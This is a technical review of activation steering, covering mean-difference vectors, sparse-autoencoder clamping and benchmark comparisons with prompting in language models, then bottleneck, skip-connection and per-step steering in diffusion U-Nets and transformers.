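# How well language-model steering techniques transfer to other modalities and architectures

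## How steering works in text transformers, and what changes elsewhere

Activation steering changes what a trained neural network does by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights. Two more familiar ways to control a network are prompting, which changes the input, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Researchers developed the main steering techniques on language models and have since tried them on image, video and sound generators, robot controllers and game-playing agents, with mixed results.

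Early steering research included work outside language. Much of it appeared on the online forum LessWrong, whose *Activation Engineering* index lists a March 2023 post about a maze-solving agent that headed for the top-right corner after a "top-right vector" was added. A post on steering the language model GPT-2-XL followed in May 2023, and one on Llama-2 in January 2024. The text transformer still became the standard setting, largely because of how it is built.

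### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, sends these vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. The numbers the network computes internally are called its activations.

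Neither part of a block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, writes the update, with normalisation left out, as

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{\le i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{mlp}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for token $i$ as it enters block $\ell$. This running sum is the residual stream.

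The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode many concepts, such as sentiment or the language of a text, as directions in activation space. If so, adding a vector along a concept's direction should strengthen the concept in the output, and subtracting it should weaken it. The residual stream is unusually well suited to this because blocks already add their outputs to it and every later block takes it as input. Its width is also constant, so a vector taken at one depth has the right number of entries at any other.

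### Activation addition and mean-difference vectors

The basic operation is activation addition. At a chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the activation $h$ by

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the strength. The early version subtracted the activations of a single pair of contrasting prompts to get $v$. Contrastive activation addition, its successor, averages over many pairs. The result is a mean-difference vector, the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it:

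$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_+} h_j^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h_j^{-}.$$

Suppose activations had only three entries, and that two polite sentences gave (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2) while two rude ones gave (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0). The polite mean is (4, 1, 1), the rude mean is (1, 2, 1), and the mean-difference vector is (3, −1, 0). A new sentence produces the activation (2, 2, 0). Adding the vector at strength 2 gives

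$$(2, 2, 0) + 2\,(3, -1, 0) = (8, 0, 0).$$

Even this toy case has two weaknesses. The first entry is now 8, but no recorded example went above 5, so the later blocks receive a value outside their usual range. A strength of 1 would have given (5, 1, 0), which is within that range. The second weakness is that the −1 in the vector comes entirely from one rude sentence whose second entry was 3, and that 3 might reflect the sentence's topic rather than its rudeness.

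*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas et al., 2024) puts most earlier methods into one formula, $a \mapsto \omega a + \lambda\beta$, and finds that nearly all of them set $\omega = 1$ and differ only in how they compute the shift $\beta$. A constant shift can push activations outside their range in training. The paper's method also fits $\omega$, so that the steered activations roughly match the spread of the target examples as well as the mean.

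*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduced an incidental difference by drawing about 90% of the training examples from a single cluster of topics. A close variant of the mean-difference vector, computed from these examples, had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, where 1 would mean the same direction. Its steering score fell by 46%.

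### Sparse autoencoders and feature clamping

A mean-difference vector requires labelled examples of the property in question. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate directions without labels. It is a small network trained to rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, an encoder computes the feature values $z$ and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

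$$z = \sigma(xW_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = zW_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The list $z$ is much longer than $x$, but training penalises every non-zero entry, and the function $\sigma$ sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Each row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Researchers name the features separately, usually by showing another language model the texts on which each feature is active.

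Feature clamping holds one feature $f$ at a chosen value $\alpha$, decodes, and adds back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild, $e = x - \hat x$. Since the decoder is linear, everything cancels except the change in that one feature:

$$x_{\mathrm{new}} = \hat x(z \text{ with } z_f = \alpha) + e = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's row in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Clamping is therefore activation addition along $d_f$, with a strength that varies from token to token. A token on which the feature already stands at $\alpha$ gets no push at all.

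### Transferring a method and transferring a vector

"Steering transfers to image models" can mean two different things. Method transfer means using the same procedure on a new kind of network and computing a new vector there. Rodríguez and colleagues did this when they fitted their maps on language models to reduce toxic text, and again on text-to-image models to control style. Vector transfer means taking a vector computed in one model or from one modality and using it in another, such as adding a direction learned from sentences while a model processes a photograph.

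Vector transfer is a stronger claim than method transfer, which requires only that the second network has some usable direction of its own. For a vector to carry over, the two sets of activations must share a geometry, or someone must find a mapping between them. Success in one kind of transfer is therefore weak evidence for the other. There is some evidence that method transfer between text models is predictable. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the behaviours that steered well in a Llama 2 model tended to steer well in a Qwen model too.

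### How well steering works on text

In text models, a plain steering vector usually has the intended effect on average but is unreliable on individual inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested contrastive activation addition on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour. The vector made the desired answer less likely for roughly a third of the questions, ranging from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst. This share was lower on datasets where the individual differences between positive and negative activations pointed the same way, because a single vector could then capture them, and where the two groups of activations separated cleanly along the vector.

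Steering is usually compared with prompting using *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 500 concepts. It tested steering on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, as they answered ordinary instructions. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. Averaged over both models, prompting scored 0.894, LoRA (a low-compute form of fine-tuning) 0.615, mean-difference vectors 0.239 and SAE features 0.165. Mean-difference vectors were much worse than prompting at producing a concept, even though they were among the best tools for detecting whether a text contained one, slightly ahead of asking a language model.

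It is debatable how far these scores generalise. The concepts come from SAE feature labels, which *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises for often being too fine-grained and for not being organised by domain or level. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled SAE features using tagged forum posts, tuned the strength for each feature, and brought SAE steering close to the LoRA score, though still below prompting. They also say that prompting has an advantage in such comparisons because these models were trained to follow instructions.

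How well steering works also depends on the task. On Gemma-2-9B, Xenos and colleagues found that contrastive activation addition scored far below prompting on AxBench (0.48 against 1.03), but above it on truthfulness (84.8 against 71.9), personality traits (77.2 against 70.4) and, narrowly, emotions. They tuned the steering strength for each concept, whereas the prompt was one short instruction, so the comparison somewhat favors steering. The results still suggest that vectors work better for broad dispositions than for the specific topics in AxBench.

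Methods from 2026 close the gap on AxBench by giving up the constant vector. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does to the activations and found that it pushes hard at some tokens and hardly at all at others, which one fixed strength cannot imitate. Their best model, A-PSR, learns a strength for every token at every layer. Flow-based activation steering (FLAS), from Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, goes further and replaces the single addition with $N$ small ones:

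$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v_\theta\!\left(h_k, \tfrac{kT}{N}, c\right), \qquad k = 0, \dots, N-1.$$

Here $c$ is a text description of the concept, $T$ sets the strength, and $v_\theta$ is a trained network that computes each change to the activation from its current value. If $v_\theta$ always returned the same vector, the formula would reduce to activation addition at strength $T$. On Gemma-2-2B, FLAS scored 1.015 with three steps and 0.837 with one for concepts absent from its training.

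| AxBench score at layer 20 (0 to 2) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | Wu and colleagues |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 | Wu and colleagues |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | Wu and colleagues |
| A-PSR (all layers) | 0.871 | 1.120 | Heyman and Vandeputte |
| FLAS, concepts seen in training | 1.025 | 1.185 | Jin and colleagues |
| FLAS, new concepts | 1.015 | 1.113 | Jin and colleagues |
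| Prompting, same new concepts | 0.762 | 1.091 | Jin and colleagues |

These gains look smaller when side effects are taken into account. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods and baselines on the same two models and added eleven measures of unintended change, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. Any steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage. On the larger model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 points and lowered the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range.

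FLAS fared worse there than in its original tests. On the smaller model, it raised the concept rating slightly more than prompting did but reduced relevance about six times as much. Training data may partly explain the weaker results, since Yang and colleagues used 500 concepts and Jin and colleagues used 16,000. Steering was attractive because a vector takes little compute, but FLAS trains almost 98 million parameters for Gemma-2-2B.

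### Tests of success

Four tests show whether steering works in a new setting: how the steering vector compares with a random vector of equal size, how much it degrades the output, how well it works on inputs not used to compute it, and how it compares with prompting or fine-tuning.

The random vector is necessary because adding any large enough vector changes what a network does. It has to be the same length as the steering vector, or the test only compares a strong intervention with a weak one. In a variant of this control, Yang and colleagues shuffle the labels on the training examples and compute a mean-difference vector as usual, which removes the concept but keeps everything else.

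However, outperforming a random vector does not establish what a steering vector controls. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from multiple-choice questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the letters without recomputing the vectors. In one rearrangement, the vectors moved the models' scores 3.00 points towards the old letters and 0.33 points away from the intended meanings. On another dataset, of moral judgements, the vectors followed the meanings more than the letters. Without the relabelling, both results would have looked like successful steering.

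Steering can do large damage to a model's general abilities even when the steered text reads well. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) reports that mean-difference steering, with a restricted choice of layers, cut the average score on five general-ability benchmarks from 71.7 to 59.0 on Gemma-2-9B and from 69.7 to 58.8 on a Mistral model. The equivalent in an image generator is a picture that shows the right concept but has lost its detail or composition.

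Steering can do more damage on new kinds of input. Yang and colleagues computed vectors from English examples and used them to steer answers to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, mean-difference vectors added the concept about as strongly as they had in English, but relevance and fluency each fell by more than twice as much. The vectors kept less than half of their overall gain, while prompting kept all of its gain.

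Steering should be compared with prompting when the network accepts instructions. Many networks do not, including maze-solving agents, for which the fair comparison is fine-tuning or retraining with a different reward. A steering vector that would be a poor choice in a chatbot may be the easiest way to control such an agent.

### What other networks lack or add

Other networks differ from text transformers in ways that affect the addition $h + \alpha v$. Diffusion models turn noise into an image, a video or a sound over repeated denoising steps, so the same vector is added to the same network many times, each time to different activations. Earlier diffusion models use a U-Net, whose layers shrink and then expand, changing width along the way. Its skip connections carry activations around the centre, bypassing any vector added there. Convolutional networks, common in image models and game-playing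 agents, keep their activations as spatial maps, so the experimenter must also choose where on the map to add the vector. Vision-language models put image tokens, often hundreds, in the same stream as the words. Recurrent networks carry a memory from one time step to the next, so a vector added to it can build up or fade.

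## Adding directions at the bottleneck of a U-Net, and the skip connections around it

A U-Net's width changes from stage to stage, so anyone steering one must choose where to add the vector. The first successful experiments used the bottleneck. Adding a vector there worked well for changing faces but poorly for choosing what kind of object a small image shows.

### The path through a U-Net

At each denoising step, a diffusion model's network predicts the noise in an image, and a fixed formula uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner image.

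A typical U-Net for faces takes an image of 256 × 256 pixels with three colour channels. Its first layers turn this into 128 feature maps of the same height and width, about 8.4 million numbers. The first half of the network, the encoder, then repeatedly halves the height and width while increasing the number of maps, until it reaches the bottleneck, which has 512 maps of 8 × 8, or 32,768 numbers. The second half, the decoder, expands these back to full size. Maps of 8 × 8 are too coarse to record where every hair and edge lies, so skip connections also give the decoder a copy of the encoder's features at each size.

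The bottleneck was a sensible place to start because each of its 64 positions summarises a large patch of the picture, so its activations were likely to describe content more than individual pixels. It also receives no skip connections. Moreover, it resembled the compact vector from which a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator, produces a picture. Researchers already knew that moving that vector in a fixed direction can add a smile or change a person's age. Diffusion models instead start from a noise image as large as the picture, and changing that noise directly tends to distort the result.

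### The discovery of h-space

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, found usable directions at the bottleneck of several existing diffusion models without changing any weights. They did not average labelled examples. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and texts in one shared space, and searched for a change $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck activations that would move the image the same way as a change of wording. For a smile, the wording went from "face" to "smiling face". The search minimised

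$$\lambda_1\left(1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}\right)+\lambda_2\,\big|P_t^{\mathrm{edit}}-P_t^{\mathrm{source}}\big|.$$

In CLIP's space, $\Delta T$ is the difference between the two texts and $\Delta I$ is the difference between the edited and original images. The two $P_t$ terms are the network's current estimates of the clean image with and without the edit, so the second part of the formula penalises unnecessary change.

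Kwon and colleagues named the space of bottleneck activations h-space and claimed it has four properties. Homogeneity means a change found on one image has the same effect on others. Linearity means scaling the change scales the effect, a negative scale reverses it, and changes for several attributes can be added together. Robustness means edits do not degrade the image. Consistency across timesteps means roughly the same change works at every denoising step.

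Most of the evidence was example pictures. A smile vector found on one face also worked on other faces, whereas a change found the same way for the network's output, the predicted noise, distorted them. Subtracting the smile vector also changed faces gradually, although the search had only added it. Random vectors of the same length made small differences and kept faces realistic when added at the bottleneck, but badly distorted them when added to the output. None of this evidence measures how often an edit fails on individual images, and steering vectors in text models proved unreliable on individual inputs.

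Most of the published edits used a small trained network to compute $\Delta h_t$ from the current activations and the step number, much as FLAS does in language models, rather than adding a constant vector. But Kwon and colleagues also averaged these changes over 20 images, and then over the denoising steps. Adding the resulting fixed vector, which is ordinary activation addition, produced nearly the same pictures, with slight differences in details such as hair.

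The edits also compared well with fine-tuning. Eighty participants chose between the bottleneck edits and those made by DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model for each attribute. They preferred the bottleneck edits overall in 95% of comparisons for ordinary facial expressions, 77% for churches, and 63% for changes that take a face outside the training data, such as turning it into a Pixar character. DiffusionCLIP was better at keeping the parts of the face in place on all five facial attributes measured. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to structural changes that the edits required.

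They also report that the edits seldom changed the overall style of an image or the objects around its main subject. In a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, one orange, a group of oranges and a sliced orange had different representations at the bottleneck, so the researchers had to gather similar images before they could find a direction. Similar images are easier to gather when every training image is a centred face.

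### Why the asymmetric process edits only the predicted clean image

Kwon and colleagues also changed the denoising formula. Let the signal level $a_t$ rise from nearly 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image, so that a noisy image is

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image and $\epsilon$ the noise. Once the network has predicted $\epsilon$, solving this equation for $x_0$ gives the predicted clean image:

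$$P_t=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{a_t}}.$$

If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the next image combines this estimate with a smaller amount of the predicted noise:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,P_t+\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,\epsilon.$$

The prediction $\epsilon$ enters twice, with opposite signs: $P_t$ subtracts it and the last term adds it back. Suppose that an edit inside the network shifts the prediction by $d$. The next image then moves by

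$$\Delta x_{t-1}=\left(-\frac{\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\sqrt{1-a_t}}{\sqrt{a_t}}+\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\right)d.$$

With signal levels of 0.50 before the step and 0.52 after it, the first term contributes −0.721$d$ and the second +0.693$d$, so the image moves by only −0.028$d$. The asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp, avoids this cancellation by using the edited prediction in $P_t$ and the original one in the second term. The image then moves by the full −0.721$d$, about 25 times as far, but the network has to run twice at each edited step, once with the edit and once without.

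Kwon and colleagues took the cancellation to mean that a shift in both terms cannot change the final image. Their proof covers a single step, however, and they checked it by adding random noise to the prediction. A shift that points the same way at every step behaves differently, as one can see by dividing the update by $\sqrt{a_{t-1}}$:

$$\frac{x_{t-1}}{\sqrt{a_{t-1}}}=\frac{x_t}{\sqrt{a_t}}+(\sigma_{t-1}-\sigma_t)\,\epsilon,\qquad \sigma_t=\sqrt{\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}}.$$

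As the sampler goes from a signal level of 0.50 to a clean image, $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0. If every prediction along the way shifts by the same $d$, the small changes therefore add up to −$d$, however many steps the sampler takes. This ignores how the network responds to its altered input. Random shifts that differed from step to step would mostly average out.

The experiments support this arithmetic. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, let their bottleneck edits affect both terms and still changed faces in the intended ways. They say that the asymmetry amplifies an edit, and that adjusting the edit's strength instead gives very similar results. They compared the results by eye, but the comparison suggests that the asymmetric process is helpful but not necessary for steering a U-Net.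 Without it, each step again needs only one run of the network.

The total effect of the asymmetric version grows with the number of steps because nothing cancels. Kwon and colleagues trained their edits with 40 steps and often generated images with 1,000, so they divided each change by 25. They also edited only the early steps, which settle the main content of the picture (steps 1,000 down to 513 for a smile). They then denoised as usual, and added some fresh noise in the final steps to sharpen detail. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still describes editing in the same three stages.

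### Principal components, labelled faces and a swap

Haas and colleagues also simplified the search for directions. They generated many faces with a model trained on celebrity photographs, recorded the bottleneck activations at every step, and computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most. Several of these directions controlled recognisable properties, including pose, gender, age and smiling, although a person had to look at the results to identify what each direction controlled.

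Random vectors of the same length as the principal components served as a control. They made only minor changes to the face, and larger random vectors quickly degraded it. The principal components therefore pass the random-vector test, at least on the faces shown. Components from models of churches and bedrooms also changed the images, but the changes were harder to interpret.

Principal components mostly captured changes to the whole face. To find local changes, Haas and colleagues computed which bottleneck directions most altered the network's output for a single image. Some of these directions opened and closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows, and had similar effects on other faces.

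The direction for a chosen property was a mean-difference vector, computed exactly as in language models. A classifier scored generated faces for attributes such as glasses or age, and the highest- and lowest-scoring faces formed the two groups of examples. A few examples were enough to find a smile direction at the bottleneck, while the same subtraction on the starting noise needed more than 200. Vectors for different attributes could be added one after another.

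The vectors also had the weakness that Xenos and colleagues found in text, where an incidental difference between the two groups of examples leaks into the result. If older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often, a glasses vector will also add age. Haas and colleagues removed such overlaps by projection. From the vector $v_1$ for one attribute, they subtracted the part that lies along the vector $v_2$ for another:

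$$v_{1\perp 2}=v_1-\frac{\langle v_1,v_2\rangle}{\|v_2\|^2}\,v_2.$$

They then edited random faces and used CLIP to measure how much each attribute changed.

| Vector added | Change in its own attribute | Same, after projection | Largest change in another attribute | Same, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.68 (age) | 0.36 (hat) |
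| Age | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.58 (age) | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.13 (smile) |

Before projection, only the age and gender vectors changed their own attribute more than any other. The glasses vector changed age more than twice as much as it changed glasses. After projection, every vector changed its own attribute most, though the glasses vector now added hats almost as strongly as glasses. Projection also weakened the age and gender edits. Mean-difference vectors thus transfer to the bottleneck of a face model, but they still change unintended attributes, a problem that a simple linear correction reduces substantially.

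To test how much of the image the bottleneck determines, Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces at every denoising step, while keeping each image's starting noise and any later noise fixed. High-level properties such as gender moved from one image to the other, but the backgrounds did not. The bottleneck does not completely specify the image because the skip connections also carry information about the noisy input to the decoder.

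### How the skip connections dilute an edit

The effect of that second route is visible in the first calculation that a decoder layer performs. As Jiang, Mao and colleagues (2023) write it in *SCEdit*, the layer takes the features $g$ coming up from below, joined end to end with the encoder features $s$ from a skip connection. Leaving out normalisation, it multiplies the joined list by a weight matrix, which splits into one part for each input. If an edit at the bottleneck changes $g$ by $\Delta$, the result is

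$$W_g(g+\Delta)+W_s s=\underbrace{W_g g+W_s s}_{\text{unedited output}}+W_g\Delta.$$

The edit remains, but it is a smaller share of the total because $W_s s$ does not contain it. If the two unedited contributions were equally large and unrelated, their sum would be about 1.4 times as long as either one, so the relative size of the edit would fall by about 29%. Skip connections at later layers can dilute it again. A stronger vector compensates only up to a point, since it also pushes the bottleneck further outside its usual range.

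An edit made just before the bottleneck avoids part of this loss. If the edited features feed both the bottleneck and a skip connection, then $s$ changes too, and the edit reaches the decoder along both paths.

In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) compared these positions on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel images in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. For each class, they learned one direction from labelled images and added it while the model generated 256 pictures. They then used a separate classifier to check whether each picture showed the intended class.

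| Where the direction was added | Size of the feature maps | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last encoder block | 8 × 8 | 97.9% |
| Bottleneck | 4 × 4 | 47.4% |
| Decoder block | 8 × 8 | 95.4% |
| Chance | | 10% |

The bottleneck result may be weaker than it looks. The full method also corrects the pixels directly in the noisiest steps, and this correction alone reached 62% accuracy in the main CIFAR-10 experiment. If it ran at the same strength here, steering at the bottleneck made the result worse than leaving it out. The steering strength may also have suited the other blocks but not this one.

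Lack of information at the bottleneck is an unlikely cause. Wang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of different blocks, and the class was clearest in the 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 blocks. As with mean-difference vectors in AxBench, detecting a concept in the activations was easier than producing it by changing them.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a 4 × 4 map has only sixteen positions, too few for a single direction to specify much about where things go. The second is that unedited encoder features bypass the bottleneck through the skip connections and dilute the change. They say the explanation depends on the setting, and their comparison cannot separate the two causes. Editing the decoder block works nearly as well as editing the encoder block, even though an edit there does not travel through both the bottleneck and a skip connection. This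 is evidence against the idea that steering needs both routes, and it favours the map-size explanation. But the decoder block also comes after some of the skip connections have joined, so an edit there avoids some of the dilution. Editing the bottleneck and the neighbouring skip features together, at 4 × 4, would test the explanations more directly.

These findings are consistent with the results on faces. The face models work on 256 × 256 images and have an 8 × 8 bottleneck, the same size as the blocks that did well on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues also steered faces at the bottleneck, using the same trained model as Haas and colleagues. They tried eight combinations, and for two of them, young women and old men, all 256 images passed the classifier without the pixel correction.

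The two tasks also differ in how much of the image has to change. The training faces are aligned, so adding a smile or changing the age leaves most of the picture in place, and the unedited skip features remain roughly correct. Drawing a frog instead of an aeroplane requires a new outline, and the old encoder features work against the edit. The face model also has skip connections around its bottleneck, so their presence alone does not prevent steering. They probably matter most when the edit has to change the layout.

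### Editing the skip connections themselves

If the skip connections carry the layout, editing them should change it. Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues tested this in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (2025), using Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose U-Net denoises a compressed version of the image. They generated image A from its prompt and stored the features on its skip connections. They then generated image B from its own prompt and the same starting noise, but replaced B's skip features with A's.

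The outcome depended on which skip connections Schaerf and colleagues replaced. Replacing those nearest the bottleneck had little effect. Replacing the next group, with maps of 16 × 16, combined the two images coherently. In one example, the result had the silhouette of A's elephant and the savannah behind it, but the stripes of B's zebra and B's colour scheme. Two connections in this group accounted for most of the effect. Replacing connections further out produced distortions or something like a blend of raw pixels. Schaerf and colleagues conclude that at this depth the skip connections carry content (shapes and their arrangement), while the main path through the decoder carries style (colours and textures).

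The features used in the first 500 of the 1,000 denoising steps determined the foreground, and those used in the last 500 determined the background, though the first and last 150 steps made little difference. An experimenter can therefore keep A's object and take the background from B by stopping the replacement halfway.

The swap can also be partial. With $f^A$ and $f^B$ for the skip features of the two images, the edited features are

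$$f=f^B+\gamma\,(f^A-f^B).$$

This has the form of activation addition, with a strength $\gamma$ and a vector taken from one contrasting pair. But the vector is specific to those two images and changes at every step, so it copies one picture's layout rather than representing a reusable concept.

On a style-transfer benchmark, replacing one skip connection matched the requested style best among the eleven results compared, with a CLIP score of 28.55. Replacing two lowered the score to 26.27 but kept the picture closer to the original, reducing perceptual distance from 0.67 to 0.57. Only two of the other methods preserved the original better, and both matched the requested style less well. Copying more of the layout evidently limits how far the style can change.

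In the same experiments, swapping the bottleneck activations in Stable Diffusion had an almost imperceptible effect, whereas Haas and colleagues had moved gender from one face to another with the same kind of swap. Schaerf and colleagues point out that the earlier results came mostly from models without text prompts, trained on narrow collections such as celebrity faces. Stable Diffusion also feeds the prompt into layers on both sides of the bottleneck, so the decoder may be able to restore what a swap removes. Kwon and colleagues had already cautioned that h-space might mean something different in models like Stable Diffusion.

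Bottleneck features can also be combined instead of swapped, as Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024) did to move content between images in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*. Schaerf and colleagues describe the procedure as calibrated to preserve the usual correlation between the bottleneck and the skip connections, which a plain swap would disturb. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses h-space to guide artistic style in models that, like Stable Diffusion, work on compressed images. It reports that the activations for different artists form separate clusters throughout denoising. These clusters show that the bottleneck contains information about style, but they reveal much less about how far editing the bottleneck can control it.

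Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a U-Net through its skip connections. When they removed half of these connections from a trained U-Net, the decoder's feature maps lost much of their structural detail, and they lost more when all were removed. They then trained small modules that add a correction to the features on each connection. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gave slightly better image quality than fine-tuning the entire model, with about 2% as many trained parameters. The correction depends on the features it receives, so the method is a light form of fine-tuning rather than a fixed steering vector. The closest thing to a constant vector on a skip connection is Wang and colleagues' encoder edit, which affects both the skip connections and the bottleneck.

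## One direction over many denoising steps

A diffusion model's input changes from pure noise to a nearly finished image during denoising, so a vector computed at one noise level may be wrong for another. Kwon and colleagues found that one averaged vector worked throughout for edits to faces, but text-to-image models and larger changes are a harder test. Some researchers compute a separate vector for every step, while others reuse one, which takes less compute but seems to require that a concept keep roughly the same direction while the image forms.

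### A separate vector for every step

Many text-to-image models take in the prompt through cross-attention layers, where each position in the image collects information from the words. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, steer the outputs of these layers to stop a model from drawing an unwanted concept. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "junco" (a small bird) and "junco, with Snoopy", and generate both images from the same starting noise. Let $c_{itk}$ be the output of cross-attention layer $i$ at denoising step $t$ and image position $k$. The steering vector is a mean-difference vector over $P$ prompt pairs and $K_i$ positions, scaled to unit length:

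$$d_{it}=\frac{1}{PK_i}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\left(c^{+}_{itkp}-c^{-}_{itkp}\right),\qquad v_{it}=\frac{d_{it}}{\|d_{it}\|}.$$

A model with 16 such layers and 50 steps needs 800 vectors for each concept.

Averaging over positions discards where in the picture the concept appeared. The steering strength brings this information back. At each position, Gaintseva and colleagues measure how far the current activation extends along the steering vector, and subtract a multiple $\beta$ of that amount:

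$$c_{itk}\leftarrow c_{itk}-\beta\,\langle v_{it},c_{itk}\rangle\,v_{it}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the component along $v_{it}$ disappears. The method uses $\beta=2$, which reverses the component without changing the activation's length, so a component of 3 becomes −3. This also makes negative components positive, which could add the concept where it was absent. A second version, with clipping, therefore skips positions where the component is negative.

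The test used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found 646 exposed body parts in the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 12 after steering, and 7 after steering with clipping. It found 18 with the best competing method.

This success depends on the projection-based strength as well as the separate vectors for each step. When Gaintseva and colleagues subtracted the same vectors at a constant strength, the method mostly failed. The CLIP score for Snoopy, which measures how well the pictures match the name, fell from 78.5 without steering to 72.7 at a constant strength of 2, compared with 45.8 at the projection-based strength. The constant strength also damaged unrelated pictures. With a nudity vector, it raised FID, a distance between generated and real images, from 14.0 to 55.3 on ordinary captions, while the projection-based version had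 an FID of 13.3.

Their results on newer models also suggest that one vector per layer can be enough for all the denoising steps. For SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and SANA, a diffusion transformer, they computed vectors in fast versions that can produce a picture in a single step. They reused these vectors at all 30 steps of SDXL and all 20 of SANA. With clipping, nudity detections fell from 282 to 26 on SDXL and from 91 to 2 on SANA. The CLIP scores for Snoopy fell to about 48 in both models, close to the result on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They did not compare these vectors with per-step vectors from the same models, so the reused vectors may work somewhat less well.

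Without clipping, reusing one direction means that the edit multiplies the layer's output by the same matrix, $I-\beta vv^\top$, at every denoising step. An engineer can multiply this matrix into the layer's weights once and avoid any extra computation at run time, although this makes it a weight edit rather than steering.

*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) also defines separate vectors for each layer and step, to balance gender, race and age in pictures for prompts such as "a photo of a nurse". It has to leave prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" alone, and it detects these from a single cross-attention layer at the first step. The activations evidently contain information from the prompt before any picture is visible.

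### One vector from the first step

*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) directly compared shared and per-step vectors in Flux.1, a diffusion transformer that generates images. In the model's first 19 blocks, the words of the prompt and the patches of the image have separate residual streams, which exchange information through attention. *SHIFT* steers the word stream, using a separate mean-difference vector for each block, step and token position.

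Konovalova and colleagues use one vector per token position, scale each to unit length, and call the set a steering field. They normally compute this field only at the first denoising step, then apply it at every step. As in CASteer, the strength varies. It depends on how similar the prompt is to the concept and on how confidently a linear classifier detects the concept in the activations.

The comparison used the fast version of Flux.1, which takes four steps. The CLIP scores below are on a different scale from those in CASteer, but a lower score still means that less of Snoopy remains.

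| Steps steered | Source of the vectors | CLIP score for Snoopy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.0 |
| All four | Each step | 18.7 |
| All four | First step | 18.7 |
| First two | First step | 18.8 |
| Last two | First step | 26.5 |

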